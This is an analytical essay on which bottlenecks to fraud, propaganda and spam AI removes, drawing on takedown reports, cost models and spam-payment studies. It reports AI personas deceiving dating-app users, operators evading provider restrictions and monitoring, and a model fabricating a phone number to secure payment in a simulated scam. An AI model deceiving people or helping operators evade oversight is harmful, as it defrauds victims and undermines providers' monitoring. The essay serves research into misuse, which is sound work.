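# Which bottlenecks on harmful activity AI removes and which it leaves in place

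## The claim that shortages of labour, skill and language limit harm

People who attempt propaganda, fraud, hacking, surveillance or weapons work usually run short of something, such as staff, expertise, an audience or a way to move money. A bottleneck is a step or resource whose scarcity limits how much harmful activity takes place. The binding constraint is the bottleneck that currently sets the limit, so easing any other changes little. Large language models are AI systems trained on text that can write, translate, converse and produce computer code. They clearly make some of the scarce resources easier to obtain, but researchers disagree about whether shortages of those resources were what limited harm.

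The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran covert propaganda aimed at Americans around the 2016 presidential election. In its 2018 press release *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people on a budget of millions of dollars a year, with separate departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance.

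Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of roughly 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, traced the sites to one operator account at LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and turned real journalists' stories into slanted versions for each country. Several people may have worked behind the account, but an automated pipeline produced the articles in all those languages without a team of translators. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, but Anthropic closed the account early, so the case doesn't show whether they would have found an audience.

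### The steps of a harmful operation

Writing is only part of most harmful operations. They have to choose targets, make content or tools, reach people, convince them, gain something and escape detection. These steps overlap, and some operations skip one. A hacker who breaks into an unpatched server, for example, doesn't have to convince anyone.

Much of the St Petersburg operation's work and spending lay outside the writing. Two of the defendants allegedly travelled to the United States in 2014 to collect intelligence for choosing targets. The agency made content for the American public through a "translator project", which used labour, skill and language together. The project had more than 80 staff by July 2016, and they wrote under personas, which are invented identities used to post or chat. The staff opened hundreds of accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter and bought political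 advertisements to reach people. They posed as American activists to win belief, and they recruited and paid real Americans to stage rallies without telling them who was paying. They rented servers inside the United States and used stolen identities and fraudulent bank accounts to stay hidden. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, a summary of a later criminal complaint against the operation's alleged chief accountant, lists advertising, infrastructure, travel, office rent and the registration of legal entities among the costs, alongside salaries and web content. The gain was political, and prosecutors did not allege that the agency had changed the election's outcome.

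Investment and romance scams are also run from staffed sites like the St Petersburg office. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a site of about 197 acres, which the Thai military showed to reporters along with scripts for the scams. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) describes similar centres in Myanmar, where thousands of foreign workers search social media for victims. Many say that recruiters trafficked or tricked them into the job and that they are beaten. An industry that holds its staff by force probably cannot find enough willing workers at the wage it wants to pay.

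Anthropic documented a dating fraud in which software did most of this conversational work. A studio based in China built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and filled them with personas that ran on Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, nearly 170,000 a day. The studio targeted users in the United States through ordinary app stores, disguising the apps during review. It made money by metering messages and matches and selling refills for in-app coins. It got much of its access to AI models through resellers that helped it get around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

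The studio, however, kept hiring people to convince users. About one profile in four belonged to a real gig worker, who made live video calls and followed users back on social media, because suspicious users would try these checks. The studio paid for each call and each follow. Even the gig workers' typing was partly automatic, since a smaller model offered them three replies to choose from. The operation still needed some labour, mostly at the point where users asked for proof.

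### The constraints

Labour means the hours of work that an operation needs, whoever supplies them. Skill means ability that few people have, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program. It includes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. A criminal with money can often hire more workers but may not be able to buy a rare skill. Language includes grammar, but an operator also has to sound like a member of the target's own community.

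Distribution is getting content or an approach in front of real people. It takes accounts, websites, advertising space or a place in an app store. Trust is the target's willingness to believe a source and act on what it says. The conversion rate, the share of people approached who do what the operator wants, is one way to observe it. In fraud, the next step is cash-out, which turns a victim's payment into money the criminal can keep and spend. It often depends on money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Weapons work needs physical materials, such as explosives, pathogens or machine parts, which cannot be downloaded.

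Willing collaborators are people who agree to take part as mules, couriers, insiders or paid demonstrators. They differ from labour because wages alone may not secure them, since they risk prison and may have scruples. The risk of detection affects every other item in the list. Each time a platform deletes an account or a bank freezes one, the operator has to buy or build another, so repeated removals make a cheap step expensive.

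Operators who use AI still have to get most of these things elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), drawing on two years of such cases, observes that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

### AI as cheap labour and expertise

The claim that AI will relieve these shortages predates the current models. Its best-known form is in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which followed a workshop at Oxford in 2017. The report calls an AI system efficient if, once trained, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of the task. Efficiency should allow attacks by people who could not afford them before, and scalability should let those who could already afford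 them attack more often. Together, they should make it worthwhile to attack targets that did not justify a skilled person's time.

Brundage and colleagues use spear phishing as their example. Ordinary phishing sends the same deceptive message to many people and is profitable despite a very low success rate. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, often in the name of a friend or colleague. It works better, but someone has to pick a valuable target, study that person's social and professional network and write something plausible, which limits how many people an attacker can target. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off between scale and effectiveness by automating some of the research and writing. They added that the attacker might no longer need to speak the target's language.

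They also expected AI to make some people more willing to attack, because automation puts distance between attacker and victim and can hide who is responsible. This affects the need for collaborators more than it affects cost, because an operation that needs fewer people has fewer who might refuse or talk. But automation can still expose an operation. In the dating-app case, the studio's personas could not go to the police, but their conversations ran through an AI company's systems, and the company noticed.

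Brundage and colleagues' forecast assumes that adequate new defences are not developed. Even then, cheaper attacks lead to more harm only where labour or expertise was the binding constraint. Their reasoning makes this plausible for spear phishing, but they did not measure it.

Later writers describe much of this as already happening rather than merely possible. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, writes that the cost of realistic fakes has collapsed, because what once took a video editor, a graphic designer or a voice actor now takes a prompt or a ready-made service. Ferrara adds that social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access, was always labour-intensive and that software can now hold the conversation. Anthropic makes a similar claim about hacking, where it saw lone operators sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled people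 a year earlier. It also observed that people still chose the targets and turned the stolen data into money, and that AI had cut the attackers' costs but left their potential payoffs largely unchanged.

### Actors, behaviours and content

The fullest early statement of this claim for propaganda is *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between researchers at Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI. It examines influence operations, which are deceptive efforts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. It uses a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which divides a campaign into the actors who run it, their behaviour and the content they spread, and it predicts changes in each. The right-hand column below lists the constraint that each predicted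 change would ease.

| Dimension | Predicted change | Constraint eased |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Lower costs attract more propagandists, of more kinds | Labour |
| Actors | Firms that sell propaganda gain an edge if they automate their writing | Labour |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow, because each post no longer needs a human writer | Labour |
| Behaviour | Costly tactics, such as trying out messages on several platforms, become cheaper | Labour |
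| Behaviour | New tactics appear, such as chatbots that work on one person at a time | Labour, trust |
| Content | Propagandists who lack the target's language or culture write more convincingly | Language, trust |
| Content | Fresh wording in every post removes the copied text that exposes many campaigns | Risk of detection |

The last two rows are connected. Investigators have often recognised foreign-run personas by small mistakes, such as a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, or a backtick where an American would type an apostrophe. A model that writes idiomatic English therefore removes the operator's need for a translator and also hides a clue to the operator's origin.

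The column omits distribution, but Goldstein and colleagues did consider it. They list infrastructure to distribute the text and an audience susceptible to it among the things a propagandist with a language model needs, alongside the model and access to it. They also name resources, message quality and detectability among the limits on existing campaigns, and they count the ability to get content in front of the target as a resource. Their rough cost comparison favours the model, provided a person can review posts much faster than write them, but it covers only the cost of producing posts.

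Their examples of what people had done with weaker models have the same gap. One person posted more than 30,000 machine-written messages to the forum 4chan. A medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to an Idaho consultation on the health programme Medicaid, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. In a field experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by students and half by the later model GPT-3. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and at the same rate on others. These results are good evidence that producing text was no longer an obstacle even then. But 4chan lets anyone post anonymously, a public consultation invites strangers to write, and legislators expect mail from people they have never met. In each case the channel was already open, but an operator with a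 new fake account on a large social network does not have such a channel.

### The case that content was never scarce

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that producing more misinformation will increase its spread only if people want more than they can find or if producers cannot make enough, and they see no evidence of either. False stories are already plentiful and cheap to produce, and a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most of them. Because attention is limited, additional articles compete for the same hours of reading.

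They give a similar answer to the fear of better-made falsehoods. Most people would never see the improvement, and reliable publishers can use the same tools. Misleading content is so rare compared with reliable content that, they calculate, AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it raises that of reliable news to tip the balance in its favour. They also argue that a language model can tailor a message but does not improve the systems that deliver it to a chosen person, so the cost of reaching people remains the limit. On this point they cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote on the subject in the same year. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, later concluded that the large effects many had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

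The evidence for this argument comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. In a footnote, they also set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation. By April 2026 the dating apps were forming such relationships with tens of thousands of users, though for money and not for politics. This shows that software can keep up the conversations, but not whether the method would also work on political beliefs.

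The two sides are partly discussing different harms. A propagandist who wants to move an election needs a large audience and has to compete for attention with everything else people read. A fraudster needs only a few victims, can write to them privately and may profit from a conversion rate too low to matter in politics. Brundage and colleagues may well be right about phishing, then, while Simon, Altay and Mercier are right about fake news. AI should bring more victims or larger audiences where labour, skill or language was the main constraint, but far more messages and roughly the same harm where the constraint was distribution, trust or cash-out.

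Distinguishing these outcomes takes more than one kind of evidence. Cost models, and measurements from before generative AI, indicate which step limited operations when people did all the writing. Experiments isolate one step, such as whether readers find a machine's argument persuasive, but the experimenter usually supplies the audience that a real operator would have to find. Takedown reports, in which companies describe abusive operations they found and removed, show many steps at once but cover only what the company caught. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable rather than typical, and it loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live. Audience data can show whether real people saw the content, and loss statistics can show whether they lost money, although victims often do not report fraud and may not know whether AI was involved. For weapons, the useful measure is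 uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the other tools available. Tests of uplift have to include laboratory work, because good answers on a screen may not work with physical materials.

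## How to work out which constraint binds

In an imaginary scam, a fraudster advertises flats that do not exist and employs typists to chat with the people who answer and ask each of them for a deposit before any viewing. In a normal week the typists hold 1,000 chats, and 10 people pay. Each payment leaves the fraudster $500 after the money mules take their cut. The scam costs $1,000 a week to run, with $600 spent on typists' wages and $400 on accounts, advertisements and finding mules. These figures and the later additions to the example are illustrative.

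The fraudster then replaces the typists with a language model that chats for one hundredth of the price. How many more people lose a deposit depends on what else the scam needs.

### What a cheaper step saves

The $600 wage bill becomes $6, so the week costs $406, about 41% of what it did before. Even if better AI made chat free, the cost would fall only to 40% of the old total, because the fraudster would still pay the other $400.

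This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program is of limited use while the rest runs at its old speed. The same holds for cost. If a step takes a share s of the total and becomes k times cheaper, the total falls to this fraction of its former level:

(1 − s) + s/k

For the flat scam, s is 0.6 and k is 100, which gives 0.406. If chat had taken only 5% of the budget, the same hundredfold saving would have cut the total by less than 5%. Knowing that AI has made a criminal task a hundred times cheaper is therefore of little use without knowing the task's share of the budget. That share has to include everything the model takes over. If the model also writes the advertisements, part of the $400 shrinks too. Other costs can rise, for example if platforms spot automated chat and close accounts sooner.

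Saving money on chats doesn't by itself increase the harm. If the fraudster keeps to 1,000 chats, profit rises from $4,000 to $4,594 a week, and the same 10 people lose the same deposits. Harm increases only if cheaper chats lead the fraudster to hold more of them or choose different targets, or if they draw someone else into the business.

### The narrowest step

The effect on volume depends on capacity, which has to be in the same unit for every step. In payments a week, the typists' 1,000 chats are worth 10. Suppose the mules' accounts can take 15 a week before banks freeze them. The output of the whole scam equals the capacity of its narrowest step:

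payments = the smaller of (chats × conversion rate) and cash-out capacity

With typists, the fraud has 10 victims, and chat is the binding constraint. With the model, the fraudster can hold ten times as many chats, enough to persuade 100 people to pay, but the mules' accounts can take only 15 payments. The number of victims rises by half instead of tenfold. The fraudster needs only 1,500 chats to reach that limit, and the other 8,500 bring in nothing.

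The step that sets the limit is easier to spot by the surplus building up in front of it than by its share of the budget, which is a poor guide. Mule accounts might take a small part of the $400 and still set the limit once chat is plentiful, because the fraudster may not be able to find more of them at any reasonable price. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that a shortage of mules limits the theft of bank passwords, which would explain why stolen passwords reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

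A fraudster who reaches the cash-out limit can also target people who can pay more. With 15 slots a week and almost free conversation, it makes sense to spend longer on them. If the average payment doubled, takings would double with no extra mules, unless banks look harder at larger transfers. Counting victims alone would not show this, so it helps to measure money as well.

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated a scam of this kind with software on both sides. Their scammers' AI agents talk partly to real victims and partly to decoys, which are defenders' AI agents that pose as victims to learn the details of mule accounts. Each campaign starts with 50 accounts. The scammer loses an account whenever a decoy captures its details, and cannot replace it. Satyam and colleagues then scaled up the scammer's side in several ways:

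| Change, by a factor of eight | Conversations before the accounts ran out | Scammer's average payoff per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| More contacts a day | 681 → 672 | 23.8 → 23.7 |
| Cheaper conversation | 758 → 543 | 29.3 → 40.1 |
| Same decoys spread over more people | 1,077 → 3,934 | 27.3 → 51.8 |

Making eight times as many contacts used up the accounts in 0.08 days instead of 0.68 and earned no more. Cheaper conversation raised the payoff from each contact, but the scammer also stayed longer with decoys and exposed accounts faster. Multiplying the two columns gives slightly lower total earnings for the campaign. Reducing the number of decoys raised total earnings about sevenfold, because each account lasted longer.

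This simulation illustrates the narrowest-step rule but is not evidence that mule accounts limit real fraud. Satyam and colleagues assumed the accounts were scarce, and they say the result follows from that assumption. A real gang could buy replacements, and their price would show how tight the limit is.

The rule fits activities that go on week after week. In a one-off project, such as building a single weapon, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each step. If a builder has a 50% chance of getting the design right and a 2% chance of carrying out the physical work, the project has a 1% chance of success. Perfect advice on the design would raise that only to 2%.

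### When an attempt pays

An attempt is worth making for a fraudster when the conversion rate times the gain exceeds the cost, so the break-even conversion rate is the cost divided by the gain. If the gain is $500 and each attempt costs $1, one person in 500 (0.2%) has to pay for the fraudster to break even. If each attempt costs 1 cent, the break-even rate is one person in 50,000 (0.002%).

The flat scam's cost per chat falls only from $1 to 40.6 cents, because the accounts, advertisements and mules still cost 40 cents per chat. Its break-even rate falls to about 0.08%. To reach 0.002%, all those other inputs would also have to become far cheaper.

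Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured the cost of the conversation in an advance-fee scam. Ten commercially hosted models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, and the same models played the buyers. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each for both sides. A real scammer would pay for only the seller's side. Even at 1.5 cents per conversation, a $35 fee would cover the cost if about one buyer in 2,300 paid.

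The cost figure probably carries over to real scams better than the payment rate does. The simulated buyers paid in 737 conversations, but they had been told to want the furniture and told that they were in a simulation. Even so, buyers told to be guarded paid in only 21% of the conversations where the model agreed to play the seller, against 87 to 92% for the other types of buyer. Guarded buyers wanted some sign of a person they could find again, and some models invented one. The model Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid every time. Buyers could not call the number in the test. Users of the Chinese studio's dating apps could ask for a video call, and the studio had to pay people to answer.

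Cheap attempts can make up for weak trust, but only while the operator can keep adding volume. Suppose people have become wary of flat advertisements and only one chat in 1,000 ends in a payment, so each chat brings in 50 cents on average. With typists at $1 a chat, the scam loses money and nobody runs it. With the model, it earns about 9 cents a chat, and the fraudster would need 15,000 chats a week to fill the mules' 15 slots. But if platforms close each account after 50 chats and the fraudster can obtain only 40 new accounts a week, the scam is limited to 2,000 chats and 2 payments a week.

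In this version, accounts limit the scam. At the original conversion rate of 1%, the same 2,000 chats would persuade 20 people, but cash-out would still set the limit at 15. The binding constraint depends partly on how much people trust the approach, so it can change even if the fraudster's tools stay the same.

### Herley's model of the implausible letter

Most fraudsters cannot tell in advance who will pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why letters that promise a share of an African fortune and then ask for fees so often name Nigeria. Nearly everyone recognises these letters, and a less notorious country would surely draw more replies. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named other West African countries.

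Sending the first scam email takes almost no effort. The work begins when somebody answers, because the scammer then has to persuade that person by email and sometimes by telephone. Most people who answer a believable email would realise it was a scam before paying, so the work spent on them would be wasted. An absurd email puts these people off at the start, and the few who still reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley argues that a more believable email would earn less, even though it would probably find more victims.

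In Herley's model a fraction d of the population would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each of them yields a net gain G, and everyone else costs the scammer C. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

d > C/(G + C)

Since G is what remains after the cost of the attempt, G + C is the sum that the scammer takes, and this is the break-even rule again. If 1% of people would pay, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the scammer has to select. Herley writes tp for the share of payers whom the scammer pursues, fp for the share of non-payers pursued by mistake and N for the size of the population. The expected return is

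(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

A scammer who chooses targets more strictly wastes less labour on non-payers (lower fp) but misses more people who would have paid (lower tp). The most profitable policy is to start with the most promising people and stop when the next group would cost more than it brings in. The rarer payers are, the sooner that happens. Herley works this out for a scammer who can rank a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time, and whose gain from a payer (G) is nine times the loss on a non-payer (C). If 10% of the population would pay, the most profitable choice is to pursue about 82% of those payers. If only 1% would pay, it is to pursue 34% of them, along with 1.3% of the non-payers. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims almost 24-fold.

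Herley also considers the case in which a failed attempt costs nothing, and sees "little point in restraint". His own numbers can be used to work out what happens when the cost falls but doesn't reach zero. Of 100,000 people, 1,000 would pay. With G nine times C, the scammer pursues about 1,630 people, and 340 of them pay. If a language model does the follow-up at one hundredth of the cost and nothing else changes, the same formulas imply that the scammer does best by pursuing about 62,600 people, of whom about 980 pay.

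We should then expect the opening letter to become more believable, because a sceptical reply no longer wastes anything valuable. The number of victims should also rise while the conversion rate falls. In this example, the number of victims nearly triples, and the conversion rate drops from 21% of the people pursued to under 2%. A low conversion rate is therefore no sign that an AI-run scam is failing. Making conversation even cheaper could add only a few more victims, because the scammer now reaches 98% of the people who would ever pay.

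Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models. They wrote that the slow work of persuading people who reply, rather than the number of replies, limits scams, and that one scammer with a laptop could now run thousands of conversations at once. That lowers C, Herley's cost per attack. They also expected a subtler and more flexible scammer to find a much larger pool of victims, which would raise d, the share of targets who are viable victims. That is a separate claim about trust, and a lower C is not evidence for it.

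Cheaper follow-up should also make it easier for people with little capital to start, because they would need less money to survive a long run of failures. Herley describes an attacker who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, with a gain large enough to be profitable in the long run. With a budget of $10,000, the attacker can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget buys 50,000 attempts and an average of 50 successes.

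All this assumes that conversation is the scammer's only expense. Pursuing 62,600 people instead of 1,630 also takes far more accounts, and believable letters will reach more people who later recognise the fraud and report it. As *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out, attacks on that scale are hard to hide and attract defenders and rival criminals.

Herley suggested that defenders could add decoys to exploit scammers' need to avoid wasted work. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, the average conversation starts to lose the scammer money once decoys make up between 55 and 60% of the people contacted. If conversations cost less, that share would have to be higher, because much of the scammer's loss comes from turns wasted on decoys. Decoys would then be more useful for exposing accounts than for wasting scammers' time.

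The main weakness of the 2012 argument is that Herley did not observe any scammer's costs or compare the returns from different letters. The many mentions of Nigeria fit his explanation, but scammers copying one another would also produce them.

### Musser's cost model of propaganda

Propaganda has no payment at the end, so Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared only the costs of producing it. His propagandist needs short social media posts and can either pay people to write them or pay people to check a model's drafts. The model has these variables:

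| Symbol | Meaning | Range that Musser used |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts that a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can produce and check a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| p | Share of drafts good enough to use, perhaps after a light edit | Any value up to 1 |
| IC | Computing cost of one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| λ | Chance, per draft, that the AI provider detects the misuse | Any value |
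| P | Cost of getting back in after detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages |

A post written by hand costs w/L. A usable post from a model costs

(w/(αL) + IC)/p

because the propagandist pays for checking and computing on every draft, including those that go in the bin. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, writing by hand costs about 36 cents a post. Checking a draft costs about 6 cents and generating it about 1 cent. If three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs a little over 9 cents.

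Computing is so cheap that the model starts to save money once the share of usable drafts passes roughly 1/α, where α is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post. If checking is four times as fast, the break-even point is about one usable draft in four. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of the variables and found an average break-even of 25%, with 95% of results between 12% and 51%. With 75% of drafts usable, the saving averaged a little over 67%, or about $3 million over ten million posts. The dollar saving ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

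The wage and output figures come from job advertisements and press reports about the St Petersburg agency and a related Russian operation, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The figure for checking speed is less reliable. Musser took it from studies of programmers working with AI, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the break-even point. He expected most operators in 2023 to keep a human reviewer. Without one, an operator's average cost falls from 44 cents a post to about 1 cent.

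Monitoring by AI companies adds P × λ to the expected cost of each draft, where λ is the chance that the draft is detected and P is what detection costs the propagandist. A detection chance below about 0.1% per draft hardly matters. To make a propagandist give up a model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time and go back to human writers, the provider would have to detect about 4% of drafts. If the propagandist can instead download a model and run it without supervision, monitoring can add no more than the cost of switching to it. Musser estimates that perfect monitoring could add roughly $1 million to $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts if no such model exists, but less than $250,000 if a downloadable model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one.

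These calculations leave out everything after the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing its content, and that the difficulty of keeping the accounts active also limits the size of campaigns. By Amdahl's law, if content took a quarter of a campaign's budget, a 70% saving on it would cut the total by 17.5%. Musser's results therefore show that propagandists have good reason to use language models, but not that they will reach more people by doing so. He adds that some will not choose the cheapest method, for instance because a large staff gives their office status.

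### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

When AI makes a step cheaper or easier, the constraint at that step may practically disappear, or it may loosen but still bind. The constraint may also soon shift to another step. The cost of starting may fall enough for new actors to enter, as Goldstein and colleagues predicted for propaganda. These outcomes can occur together, but they have different consequences and leave different evidence.

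| Outcome | In the flat scam | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Mules can take 1,000 payments a week, so ten times the chats bring 100 payments | Victims or audiences grow nearly as fast as attempts, and operators with no typists do as well as those with many |
| Loosened | The model only drafts replies, typists manage 1,300 chats, and 13 people pay | Harm grows, operators still pay for the step, and those with better models do better |
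| Moved | Chats rise tenfold and payments rise from 10 to 15 | Attempts grow much faster than harm, while spending and prices rise at another step |
| New actors | The original fraudster gains little, but people who could not afford typists start similar scams | More operators appear, with less money, skill or command of the language than before |

Message counts cannot distinguish these cases because they could rise in all of them. Prices at the other steps are more informative. If the limit moved to cash-out, for example, mules should be able to demand a larger cut. Reports of what gangs buy, whom they recruit and what they pay are therefore as useful as reports of what they do with AI. If a model has made writing cheaper but an operator still spends most of its money on accounts, the limit is more likely to be accounts than writing.

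Fraud losses can rise for reasons other than AI. Banks may have introduced faster payments, which make stolen money easier to cash out and harder to recover, or more victims may have reported their losses. Comparing similar groups is a better test. If language was the binding constraint and AI removed it, losses should have grown fastest where few foreign fraudsters spoke the local language, and much less among English speakers, whom fraudsters could already address. If losses grew equally in both groups, something else probably caused the rise.

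The arrival of new actors is harder to detect, because a beginner may steal too little to change loss totals much. Beginners may even add nothing to the total if they compete with established gangs for the same money mules. Investigators can look at who runs the operations they uncover, but beginners will be over-represented because they make more mistakes and are easier to catch. A growing share of beginners among those caught would be stronger evidence if detection methods had stayed the same.

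## What limited spam, fraud and propaganda before generative AI

When people or simple templates did the writing, researchers measured what limited several harmful activities. Some of these researchers worked from inside a criminal operation.

### Spam and its buyers

In 2008 the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one group's control, was sending spam for an online pharmacy. Each computer fetched a template, a list of addresses and lists of words, then filled in the template to make each email slightly different. Storm's operators had already automated the writing of individual messages.

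In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a spam network by running eight of the computers that relayed orders to the machines sending the mail. They changed the links in some of the emails the network was already sending, so that people who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. Visitors could fill a basket but got an error page at checkout, and the team counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They also altered spam offering fake postcard software that would have infected the reader's computer, replacing the software with a harmless program.

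| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Postcard emails |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by the recipients' mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy made one sale for every 12.4 million emails. Mail servers rejected about three quarters of them, and filters caught most of the rest. In the team's test accounts, fewer than one in 10,000 of the pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Better writing could have influenced only the few people who saw a message.

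The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which implies that the whole pharmacy campaign made roughly $7,000 a day in sales. But spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 to send this batch, and advertisers usually kept only about half of the sales. The team concluded that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be profitable, and they suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. On their figures, even an email that sold ten times as well would have earned only about $39 per million after the split, about half the price of delivery, so delivery was the expensive step. The team warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, since a different product or tactic would give different results.

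### The banks behind the shops

A shop that advertises through spam also needs a way to take card payments. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010 and worked out which sales organisations ran the shops selling drugs, replica watches and pirated software. They placed more than 100 orders and learned from the card issuer which banks had received the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised.

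Spammers could replace web addresses and hosting more easily than the merchant accounts that let their shops accept cards. A web address cost under a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and the provider held back part of the revenue as security. When Levchenko and colleagues ordered again from the main sellers four months later, they found only one new bank.

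A small number of banks doesn't necessarily mean that banks limited sales. If the existing accounts could process every order, another account would not have increased pill sales. A better test is what happens when accounts are closed, and brand owners began trying to get them closed in late 2011 by complaining to the card networks.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales organisations for two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and obtained data on about 170 of the complaints. Whenever a merchant account dropped out of use, they checked what happened to their next order from the same seller:

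| Next order from the same seller | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Most sellers found another bank, but providers commonly held back 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller forced out of a bank could lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

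Software sellers fared worse than drug sellers. One large software company pursued every new account that sellers of its pirated products opened, and 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints led to no further successful order, compared with 4 of 32 drug accounts. In November 2011 one software seller told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A Latvian bank that had served these sellers collapsed at about the same time, so the complaints may not explain all of the damage.

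The drug sellers adapted, but this made selling harder. Some asked new customers for photo identification or a prescription to catch investigators making test purchases. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now being completed. Others dropped brand names or disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success.

These results show that the shops could not survive without card payments. Until the complaints began, though, the accounts apparently coped with the orders that came in, and sales were limited by the number of buyers the spam could reach. A tool that got more mail past the filters would have increased sales in 2010, but in 2012 it would mostly have brought software sellers orders that they could not charge for.

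### Why stolen passwords far outnumber thefts

Criminals who steal bank passwords face a different problem, which is getting the money out of the accounts. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from US Regulation E, which limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. Most banks promise to refund the full loss.

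Banks that refund stolen money must be able to reverse or trace the transfers that a password allows. Otherwise, any customer could move their own savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect the refund, and banks could not afford to offer refunds.

Thieves get around this with money mules. In one of Florêncio and Herley's examples, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule who believes the job is real. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires the other $8,100 abroad. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has lost $8,100, the amount the thief gained. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

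Each theft therefore uses up some or all of a money mule's capacity to move funds. The journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and were worth slightly under $10,000 each to a gang. Researchers watching one botnet, Torpig, saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days. At that rate, and with one transfer per mule, the botnet would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every password. The network equipment company Cisco suggested in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule.

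The low price of stolen logins, which Herley takes as a sign that mules are scarce, is weaker evidence than it looks. One seller offered access to accounts holding $10 million for $500, but researchers had seen only such offers, not completed sales. Florêncio and Herley had argued earlier that prices in these markets are low because cheating is rampant and much of what is on offer is worthless. They also name banks' fraud detection as a possible bottleneck alongside mules.

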